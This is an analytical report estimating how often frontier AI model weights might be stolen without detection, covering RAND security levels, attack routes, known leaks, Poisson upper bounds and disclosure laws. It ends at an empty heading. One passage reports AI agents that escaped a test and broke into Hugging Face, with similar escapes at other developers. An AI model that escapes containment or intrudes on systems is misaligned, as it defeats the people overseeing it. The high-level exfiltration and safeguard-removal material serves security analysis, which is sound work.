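# Estimating how often frontier model weights have been stolen without anyone noticing

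## What model weights are, who might steal them and what is publicly known

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, called its architecture, and a very long list of weights that determine what those operations produce. Training is expensive, and the developer saves the resulting weights as a set of files. Some developers publish these files for anyone to download, and models released this way are called "open-weight". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the files of their strongest models to themselves and let customers use these closed models over the internet. The few companies that build the most capable models are called frontier developers.

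Weight theft means that an unauthorised party obtains a usable copy of a closed model's weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft by a foreign state. It is harder to know how many thefts have happened without the developer's knowledge, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place and the developer's model keeps working as before.

### What a copy gives its holder

Someone who has a model's weight files does not need the developer's staff, data or training hardware. They need only two other things, according to RAND (2024), the US research organisation whose study of weight security supplies much of this field's vocabulary. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The other is the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. By comparison,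 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These 2024 figures are dated, but running a finished model is still vastly cheaper than making one.

A stolen copy also comes without the developer's controls. A company that serves its model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, points out that thieves could remove the safeguards from a closed model, much as people already do with open-weight ones. Thieves would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to be cautious.

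RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes and reasoned that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This advantage shrinks if the thief copies slowly. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about four and a half hours. Spreading the transfer over a month requires less than one megabyte a second, a small flow to pick out of a busy data centre's traffic.

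A state might steal weights to catch up with a rival. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that such a theft could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. "Years" looks high for models already on sale, because Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than one year behind the best closed ones. A state that steals a released model therefore gains perhaps some months over what it could download for free. It gains more if the developer has not released the model. A state might also want the weights for study. Attackers can already use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed ones, and the closed model's own weights would presumably work better.

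A state that stole model weights would have good reasons to keep the theft secret. Announcing it would prompt the developer to look for how the state got in. That access is probably worth more than any single model, because models become outdated quickly and the next one may be stored on the same servers. Publishing the weights would also give them to every other state, and admitting the theft could bring sanctions or retaliation. Criminals who take weights have to sell them or demand a ransom, and leakers usually want an audience, so both tend to reveal the theft. An intelligence service can run the model on its own computers without doing any of these things.

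### Losses that are easy to confuse with weight theft

News coverage uses "stolen AI" to mean several different things, and anyone who counts them all will estimate a much higher rate of theft than someone who counts only cases where weights were copied.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, which the imitator collects by sending the target model many questions. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models. Distillation copies a model's abilities, often imperfectly, without the weights leaving the developer's servers. The queries go through the developer's own service, so the developer can log them.

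A rival who steals code or trade secrets learns how to build a model but still has to pay for the training run. RAND treated this kind of theft as harder to prevent than theft of the weights. An architecture contains far less information than the weights and can leave over a network or in an engineer's head, and many more employees need to know it. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the full weight files, so a developer can keep those files behind interfaces that resist copying.

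Attackers can also use a model without authorisation through somebody else's account. In one version, which security firms call "LLMJacking", criminals steal a company's login credentials for a language model and use or resell the access, leaving the company with the bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of $1 million at some organisations. In these cases the developer still runs the model and can shut the intruder out. The victim also eventually finds out from the bill, which copying the weights would not produce.

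### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and a developer at that level should be able to withstand attackers of that class.

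| Security level | Attacker the developer should withstand | Rough ceiling on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
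| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND described the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so the boundaries between them are imprecise. Even the two highest levels are meant to stop only most operations of the matching class, so some could succeed.

The scale has two limitations for estimating thefts. It describes how an attempt would probably go, but not how many attempts there have been, so a developer at SL2 may have lost nothing to states because no state has attacked it. It also rates protection as a whole, without a separate figure for the chance that the developer would notice a successful theft, and two companies at the same level could differ a good deal on that.

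### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). It also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves. She said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what defending against China would take.

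Anthropic disputed the characterisation. According to Faisal, the company objected that RAND carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which could not verify the report independently.

The objection has some force, because outside assessors can miss controls that a company does not advertise, though they can miss weaknesses too. But in an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic itself declared two kinds of attacker "out of scope": sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. The company says that its current protections do not cover them and that every other frontier developer falls short in the same way. Whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it therefore makes little difference to the risk of theft by a capable state.

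The company's "out of scope" admission covers only the most skilled attackers and the best-placed insiders. It leaves open how well the company would withstand a routine state operation that used known techniques, and most state hacking is probably of this kind.

Less is public about other developers. Bengio and colleagues found that some commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. The gap is unlikely to close soon. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Each of these measures could slow model development. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. If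 Anthropic is right about the industry, companies have been exposed to the strongest attackers for as long as they have held frontier weights.

### The public record

The best-known incidents at AI companies differ in what the taker got and who the taker was.

- Early 2023, OpenAI's internal forum. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging and took details of employees' discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems that house the models, according to the New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual.
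- March 2023, LLaMA. Meta was sending the weights of this language model to approved researchers when an unidentified person posted them for public download.
- January 2024, "Miqu". An employee of a customer with early access posted the weights of an older model from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.
- January 2026, the conviction of Linwei Ding. A US jury found Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese technology companies, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The case did not concern model weights.

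Weights got out in two of these cases, LLaMA and Miqu. RAND was referring to both when it counted at least one, "and arguably two", irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless state that, as of December 2025, no weight theft had been confirmed and publicly documented. Both statements can be true only if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft. Miqu does count under the definition given above, because people with no right to a closed model's weights obtained a working copy. LLaMA is borderline, because Meta was already distributing the files outside the company. An estimator can include or exclude these cases but should say which. Both developers soon learned of the leaks because the leakers published the files.

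Bengio and colleagues' finding only covers the period up to December 2025, and at least one later incident is closely related to it. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In November it confirmed that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The company linked the breach to a cybercriminal group. No frontier developer's closed model appears in the reports. The meaning of "incomplete" also affects how the incident is classified, because a fragment of a weight file will not run and falls outside the definition, whereas a saved copy of a half-trained model might run well enough to fall inside it.

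Opinions differ widely on how much theft this record misses. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2024 that he assumed China had fully penetrated the American AI labs and was copying their research and code every night. Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, expressed a similar view in 2025. Others correctly respond that nobody has produced evidence that a state has stolen model weights.

### The three states of a theft

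At any given time, a weight theft is either unnoticed by the developer, known to the developer but not to the public, or publicly known.

A theft is in the first state, unnoticed, as long as the developer doesn't know about it. The thief knows, and an intelligence agency might have spotted the files on a foreign server. The state ends when the developer learns of the theft, whether from its own monitoring or from an outside tip.

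A theft can stay in the second state for a long time. The break-in at OpenAI's forum, which involved no weights, became public through a newspaper about fifteen months after the company told its staff in April 2023. Reporting laws may now shorten such delays for some incidents. A theft can also skip the second state if the thief posts the files and the developer finds out at the same time as the public.

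A theft is classified by whether the developer knows about the copying, and a developer can know about a break-in without knowing that anything was copied. Fireworks said in its first notice that it had found no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). The company revised this about a month later. If its investigators had stopped at the first finding, Fireworks would have known about the intruder but not about the loss of model files.

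## What the absence of confirmed thefts can show

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole frontier weights. Such thefts may be rare, but they could also be common if they seldom become public. A short calculation shows how high the rate could be, and it requires a clearly defined event to count.

### What to count

State law already offers one usable definition of which developers to count. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, a question on the prediction market Manifold,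 uses both thresholds and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that probably met them as of 2025. The question's price of 50% is not evidence of anything, because so little money has gone into it. It may become easier to settle who belongs on the list, because New York's financial regulator will publish the names of large frontier developers that file with it, according to a summary by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

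Using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations affects both the number of recorded cases and the exposure. LLaMA and Miqu both fall well short of the threshold, so applying it leaves zero public cases instead of one or two. A broader definition also includes more companies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Averaging over all 12 could hide a high theft rate at the two or three that a spy service would attack first.

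The exposure period should start when the weights became worth stealing. Early 2023, around the release of GPT-4, is a reasonable date, though GPT-4 probably falls below the 10²⁶ threshold, so applying that threshold would give a later start. Five developers over three years make 15 developer-years, a round figure used in the examples that follow.

A definition of theft must also specify what the thief ends up with. The Manifold question counts a complete set of weights, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model) at least 70% of the way through training. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI, is much looser. It covers "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself, so it would include an intruder who opened the files but copied nothing.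 The 70% threshold is arbitrary, and a half-trained new model might well outperform a finished older one. For estimating how many stolen models are in other hands, a better test is whether the thief's copy runs. Under this test, a thief who takes the files piece by piece commits the theft on the day the pieces add up to a working model.

Repeated copying is harder to count than partial copying. Suppose an intruder spends a year inside one developer's network and copies two finished models and one half-trained checkpoint. That is one theft if the unit is the intrusion, two if it is the finished model, and three if it is any copy that runs. Counting intrusions works best statistically, because copies made through the same access are likely to be discovered together.

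One intruder's continuous access to one developer's weights can be counted as one theft if it yields at least one working copy, wherever the developer or its partners store the weights. The estimate should cover thefts between two stated dates that the developer still doesn't know about on the second date. The count depends on that second date because a theft drops out once the developer learns of it.

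The same belief can also sound mild or alarming depending on how an estimator expresses it. A rate of 0.2 thefts per developer-year is one theft per developer every five years. Over 15 developer-years, that rate gives three expected thefts and a 95% chance of at least one. A rate ten times lower gives 0.3 expected thefts and a 26% chance of at least one. At higher rates, the chance of at least one theft is less informative because it is near certainty for both three and sixty expected thefts. Two people who both say that a theft has "almost certainly" happened may therefore disagree about the rate by a factor of twenty. An estimate is easier to use if it gives the rate and the number of developer-years, since readers can calculate the other figures from those.

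### The limit that zero public cases sets

Let r be the rate of theft per developer-year, T the number of developer-years and p the public-knowledge probability, the chance that a theft is public by the date of the estimate. The expected number of thefts is rT, and the expected number of public ones is rTp. If thefts happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Under that distribution the chance of seeing none when the expected number is m is exp(−m). So

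P(no public theft) = exp(−rTp).

The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which a completely empty record would have only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−rTp) to 0.05 gives rTp = 3.0, and therefore

r ≤ 3/(Tp).

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has yet had. The difference here is p, because doctors in a trial usually see a side effect if it occurs.

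| Chance that a theft is public (p) | Upper limit on thefts per developer-year, for T = 15 | Upper limit on expected thefts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 300 |

If half of all thefts become public, a rate above 0.4 thefts per developer per year would probably have produced a public case, so the absence of confirmed thefts is informative. If only one in twenty becomes public, that limit rises to four per developer per year. The record is then compatible with thieves taking the weights of all five developers every three months for three years, so it rules out almost no rate that anyone believes.

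The limit on the total is 3/p, whatever the value of T. Another year without a public case lowers the limit on the yearly rate but not the limit on the total. Adding developers to the list doesn't lower the limit on the total either.

These figures are upper limits, and a limit of 60 is no reason to think that there have been 60 thefts, or even one. Nor do they mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning a view of the probable rate before looking at the public record. Suppose someone starts out giving equal probability to no thefts at all and to a rate of 0.2 per developer-year. After 15 developer-years with no public case, the probability they give to the higher rate should fall to 18% if p is 0.5, but only to 46% if p is 0.05. Someone who thinks that thefts rarely become public should therefore barely change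 their estimate, which will depend mostly on what they already believed about state espionage.

The formula uses a single value for p, but p differs greatly between kinds of thief. For people who publish what they take, p is close to 1, so the record limits their rate to about 0.2 thefts per developer-year. Dropping the size threshold and including LLaMA and Miqu raises the 3 in the formula to 6.3, or to 4.7 if only one of them counts, and T must also increase to cover the extra developers. These limits do not apply to a spy service that keeps its copy secret. Leaks and state thefts need separate rates, and the empty record is strong evidence only about leaks.

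Recent thefts have also had little time to become public. Suppose that half of all thefts eventually become public, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages two years. For thefts spread evenly over the past three years, the average chance of being public by now is 0.24, and the upper limit rises from 0.4 to about 0.8 thefts per developer-year. If theft has become more common as models have become more valuable, the real p is even lower, because more thefts are recent.

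The formula also treats developer-years as independent, which is doubtful. A state might break into three companies through one flaw in software they all use, then lose access to all three when one company finds the flaw. Such thefts would all become public or all stay hidden. Fifteen developer-years without a public case therefore amount to fewer than fifteen independent observations, so the true upper limit is higher than the formula gives.

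### Noticing and disclosing

If a theft can become public only through the developer, p is n times d, where n is the chance that the developer learns of the theft and d is the chance that a theft it has learned of becomes public. Different values of n and d can give the same p but different limits on the number of unnoticed thefts. When p is 0.05, the limit on the total is 60 expected thefts. If n is 0.1 and d is 0.5, up to 54 of those are unnoticed. If n is 0.5 and d is 0.1, up to 30 are unnoticed, and the developers know about the other 30 but have not disclosed them.

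Outsiders can raise p by exposing a theft before the developer notices it. For example, a government might indict the thieves, or a defector might talk. If the chance of such exposure is q, independent of what the developer does, then p = 1 − (1 − nd)(1 − q). With n at 0.1, d at 0.5 and q at 0.05, p is just under 0.1, and the upper limit falls from four thefts per developer-year to about two. Even a small chance of outside exposure can therefore lower the limit considerably when the developer is unlikely to notice a theft.

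The standard of proof also affects p. Under the Manifold question, a theft counts only if a government names a Russian actor, if the victim or a major security firm names one and a large news outlet corroborates it, or if there is an investigation with on-the-record statements. A report in one newspaper based on anonymous sources would not count. A stricter standard for "confirmed" lowers p, so the absence of confirmed thefts rules out less.

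Evidence about d comes mostly from ordinary companies. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed firms had disclosed with attacks that firms had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. It drew on a pool of 320 incidents over six years and counted an attack as withheld only if the firm clearly knew of it before anyone outside did. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was revealed, against 0.7% for a disclosed one. The fall was 4.8% for attacks that firms had withheld for at least two weeks. This pattern is consistent with managers disclosing minor attacks and hiding serious ones.

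Part of the larger fall may be punishment for the concealment. Amir and colleagues allowed for this in a separate analysis, and noted that such punishment would make their estimate of withholding too low. The estimate rests on a model in which a manager compares the share price after disclosing an attack with the price after saying nothing. As investors grow more suspicious, they mark down a silent firm further in case it is hiding an attack. Amir and colleagues inferred from the two price falls that managers disclose an attack once investors already put its likelihood at about 40%.

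That 40% is the level of outside suspicion at which disclosing an attack becomes better for the firm than hiding it, so it can't be used in the formula as the disclosure probability, d. The study can't be used to estimate d directly either, because its data include withheld attacks only if they later became public. It does give a reason to expect a low d for a quiet state theft, where outsiders have nothing specific to suspect and the news is bad.

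In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading around attacks that companies withheld, so some of the managers who kept quiet knew that the news would move the share price. Managers were less likely to trade on the information where state law clearly required them to report an attack than where they could decide whether it met the threshold for disclosure. This is mild evidence that a clear legal duty changes behaviour. Both studies predate the current US rule for listed companies, which may have increased disclosure since.

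AI developers differ from these firms in some ways that make a theft less likely to become public and others that make it more likely. US state breach laws mostly protect personal data, which a weight theft doesn't expose, so one of the usual pressures to disclose is missing. But AI companies tend to leak information, and a developer might even want a Chinese theft known because it would strengthen the case for government help with security.

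The break-in at OpenAI's internal forum is the most instructive case from a frontier developer. According to the New York Times, executives told the board and staff but decided against a public statement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either. The story came out fifteen months after the staff meeting, through people who had known of the break-in. A value for d therefore means little without a date, because the incident counts as undisclosed after one year and as disclosed after eighteen months. If only a small security team and a few executives knew about a weight theft, fewer people could leak the news than in this case, where the whole company knew.

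Disclosure came faster in a case from July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, but Hugging Face had already gone public and may have been close to identifying the source. This fits the idea that companies disclose incidents when outsiders already suspect something. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. When someone steals a copy of a model, there is no comparable victim to raise the alarm.

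None of this evidence establishes the value of d, the probability that a noticed theft is publicly confirmed. For a state theft, a range of 0.2 to 0.7 within two years seems defensible, but it is a judgement that no dataset supports. Combined with a purely illustrative 0.1 probability that a theft is noticed, this range gives an upper limit of between three and ten thefts per developer-year.

### Laws that could force disclosure

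Four sets of rules might raise d. Only the European one names the theft of weights as reportable in itself.

| Rule | What triggers a report on weights | Deadline | Who sees the report | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | First anonymised summary due from 1 January 2027 |
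| New York, RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | First anonymised summary due from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights; no injury needed | Five days from awareness | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The reporting measures require none |
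| US SEC rule | A cyber incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days from that judgement | Everyone | Each filing is public |

The injury condition in SB 53 excludes nearly every theft that matters here. A spy service that copies a model and runs it quietly injures nobody, at least at first, so the developer has nothing to report. Another category in the law covers catastrophic harm, including property damage above $1 billion, but only when the model itself does something, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control. On that wording, theft by a person would not qualify, even though a frontier model's weights could be worth that much. A model that copied itself out might qualify if enough harm followed.

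The same condition makes the coming statistics nearly useless for this purpose. California's first summary could report no weight thefts, but that would be the expected result whether there had been none or fifty. From 2027, the state's attorney general must also publish anonymised summaries of whistleblower reports, which could in principle reveal that employees have raised concerns about a theft. The law exempts the incident reports themselves from public-records requests and requires them to include little beyond the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

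The law is narrow. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

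An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, also published by the State Senate, listed theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised access to weights among its safety incidents. It required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this with California's narrower wording. They kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, which runs from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DWT warns that both states' laws could be prime targets for the federal campaign against state AI regulation.

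Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, with an identical definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable even where it has caused no harm, because the government would learn little from a report that arrives after mass injury. The argument is even stronger for estimating thefts, since the ones missing from the record are those that look harmless.

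The EU code comes closest to what an estimator would want. It requires developers to report breaches that their model's "involvement" led to, which is an awkward fit for theft because a copied model is involved only passively. But the glossary's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised actors, which makes little sense unless ordinary theft counts. After the initial report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

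Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act, the law behind the code, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the relevant rules began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Because the reports go to officials, the code has little effect on the public's p and a larger effect on the officials'. If the AI Office has received no report of a weight theft, officials there can set d to the chance that a developer obeys the code, and the same formula gives them a tighter limit than it gives anyone outside.

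Only the rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires disclosure directly to the public. As adopted in July 2023, it requires companies that file reports under US securities law, chiefly those with listed shares, to describe a material cyber incident in a public filing. The company decides whether an incident is material. A firm whose value lies almost entirely in its models could hardly call the theft of one immaterial, but a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising might. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", which leaves room for a long investigation. The US Attorney General can also postpone the filing on grounds of national security or public safety, which could easily apply to theft by a foreign state. Bengio and colleagues' finding suggests that no such filing had confirmed a weight theft by December 2025.

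The deadlines under all these rules start only when the developer discovers an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, becomes aware of one or judges the damage material, so the rules cannot reveal a theft the developer has not noticed. Suppose n is 0.1 and d is 0.5, which gives the limit of four thefts per developer-year. A disclosure law that everyone obeyed and that made all reports public would raise d to 1 and lower the limit to two. Better monitoring that raised n to 0.5, with no change in the law, would lower the limit from four to 0.8.

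## How often state spies succeed against comparable targets

The public record gives only an upper bound on the rate of theft. A central estimate has to come from outside AI, from how often states have obtained other well-guarded secrets. There is more evidence about those secrets, but it has the same flaw as the AI record, because nearly all of it concerns spies who were eventually caught.

### Choosing what to compare with

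A reference class is the group of past cases used to judge a new one. The choice of class can affect the estimate more than any later analysis.

The Cato Institute (2021), a Washington think tank, built a database of people identified as spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019. It put the yearly chance of spying and being found out at about 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born resident and 1 in 13.1 million for a native-born American. If a developer let 50 employees read its weights, even the higher rate would produce only about one identified spy every 44,000 years.

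Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, gave a very different answer in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who they are at least 98% confident would not steal the weights. Even if each of 50 employees had a 98% chance of staying honest, the chance that all of them would is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

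Neither figure is a usable estimate. Cato's rate covers the general population, most of whom have no secrets worth buying, and it includes only spies the authorities identified. Nevo's 2% measures how well an executive can know an employee, not how often such employees steal, and it has no time period.

No single set of past cases resembles weight theft in every way that matters. Commercial hacking cases involve similar companies, but the attackers often wanted something less valuable. Atomic spies stole secrets of similar importance, though they took them out on paper and in their heads. A better method is to break the theft into stages and find a suitable comparison for each one.

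### From attempt to copy

The rate of theft per developer-year, r, can be written as

r = a × w × c,

where a is the number of serious attempts per developer-year, w is the chance that an attempt reaches the weights, and c is the chance that an attempt which gets that far brings out a working copy. A serious attempt here means a whole operation, with people and money assigned to getting the weights, however many phishing emails it sends. Someone who counts every email as an attempt needs a far smaller w. Mixing the two definitions could inflate the answer a thousandfold.

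Nobody has published a figure for *a*, the number of state attempts on each developer per year. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study that set out the security levels, RAND judges that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard state operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. If one such state directed 1% to 5% of 100 operations at five frontier developers, split evenly, each developer would face 0.2 to 1 attempt a year from that state. These percentages are guesses, and were probably lower in early 2023 than they are now. Some attempts also begin with an employee who approaches the state.

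There is more to go on for w. RAND listed 38 types of attack and asked experts how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry them out. These are some of the results:

| Type of attack | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
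| Going through a supplier's services or equipment | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Breaking physical hardware security | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

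The scores in this table are not direct estimates of w. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. It imagined the victim as an average technology company at SL1, with weaker security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Each score describes the most capable actor in its class, and the experts agreed less about states than about criminals. The low scores for hardware attacks apply best to a well-defended developer, because RAND assumed the defence was in place for those attacks.

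Combining the scores is also difficult because real operations involve both sequences of steps and alternative routes. An operation that needs three steps in a row, each with a 70% chance, succeeds 34% of the time. If it can instead try three independent routes, each with a 20% chance, it succeeds 49% of the time. The scores support the view that a standard state operation would usually gain a foothold at an ordinary technology company, but they are little help in estimating the chance of reaching the weights at a company near SL3.

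The third link, c, has no data for AI at all, although thefts of other large files bear on it.

These gaps matter because two sets of values, neither of which I would call absurd, give expected totals that differ by a factor of 210. With 0.2 attempts per developer-year, a 10% chance of reaching the weights and a 20% chance of copying them, r is 0.004, which gives 0.06 expected thefts over 15 developer-years. Raising these values to two attempts, 60% and 70% makes r 0.84 and the expected total 12.6.

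The number of attempts accounts for a tenfold difference, more than either of the other links. An intelligence agency that knew how often states target AI developers could therefore narrow the range considerably.

### Known intrusions into technology companies

The best-known list of cases, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), has 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152. The list leaves out spying on other countries and on American firms in China, as well as many smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. Among incidents where CSIS could identify the actor and the purpose, 46% involved hacking and 54% were aimed at commercial technology. If that second share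 holds for the whole list, about 120 cases were aimed at commercial technology, or roughly five a year across the American economy.

Five a year seems low, partly because one entry can cover many victims. The entry for the 2010 attack on Google also covers more than 30 other companies, and an entry for a Chinese army hacking unit covers 115 American victims. Entries can also be dated long after the spying began. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, appears under 2008, when the Justice Department charged him, but prosecutors traced his spying back to at least 1979. CSIS warns that the list probably understates the problem and that a rising count may reflect more reporting rather than more espionage.

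Official figures are much larger. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) quotes Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, as saying in January 2022 that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. Wray added that the FBI opened a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours. That is about 730 cases a year, compared with about ten on the CSIS list. An investigation starts from a suspicion and may find nothing, so the difference is not a count of hidden thefts.

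Neither source gives a success rate. CSIS includes a few failures, such as an attempt on Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2011. But failed operations rarely make the news, and nobody lists the firms that spies never tried to break into.

The SolarWinds attack is unusual because we know roughly how many organisations the hackers could have targeted, as well as how many they chose. From 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used software product. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organisations installed it, and that the hackers then chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and Cisco, for further intrusion. The hackers controlled each of these intrusions by hand, so staff and interest presumably limited them to using about 1% of the access they had. A frontier AI developer would be an obvious target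 for further intrusion. The case is less helpful for estimating how often such intrusions end in theft, since the public still doesn't know everything the hackers copied.

Several other intrusions reached the technology companies most wanted to protect. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that hackers linked to China had spent more than two years inside the chipmaker NXP's network and taken chip designs. Microsoft said in early 2024 that Russian state hackers had read senior executives' email and used what they found to access some of its source code. F5, which sells equipment that manages network traffic, disclosed in October 2025 that state hackers had copied part of its main product's source code. F5 had learned of the intrusion in August, and the US Justice Department had allowed it to delay telling investors.

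These cases show that states can get through all the stages at companies with large security budgets. They can't be turned into a rate, because they were drawn from thefts that succeeded and became public. A fairer count would start with a fixed list of companies, such as the 20 largest American software and chip firms, and search for known state thefts at each. Suppose that search found five thefts in 200 company-years, a rate of 0.025 per company per year. If only one theft in ten becomes public, the true rate is 0.25. The correction for hidden cases therefore multiplies the estimate by ten, and the probability that a theft becomes public is as poorly known for these firms as it is for AI developers.

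The CSIS list contains one useful fact about c. In August 2006, Chinese hackers downloaded 10 to 20 terabytes from the US Defense Department's unclassified network, five to ten times the size of a trillion-weight model. Size alone therefore did not prevent a large theft twenty years ago, although that network was much less closely guarded than a frontier developer's weight storage should be.

### Four spies at Los Alamos

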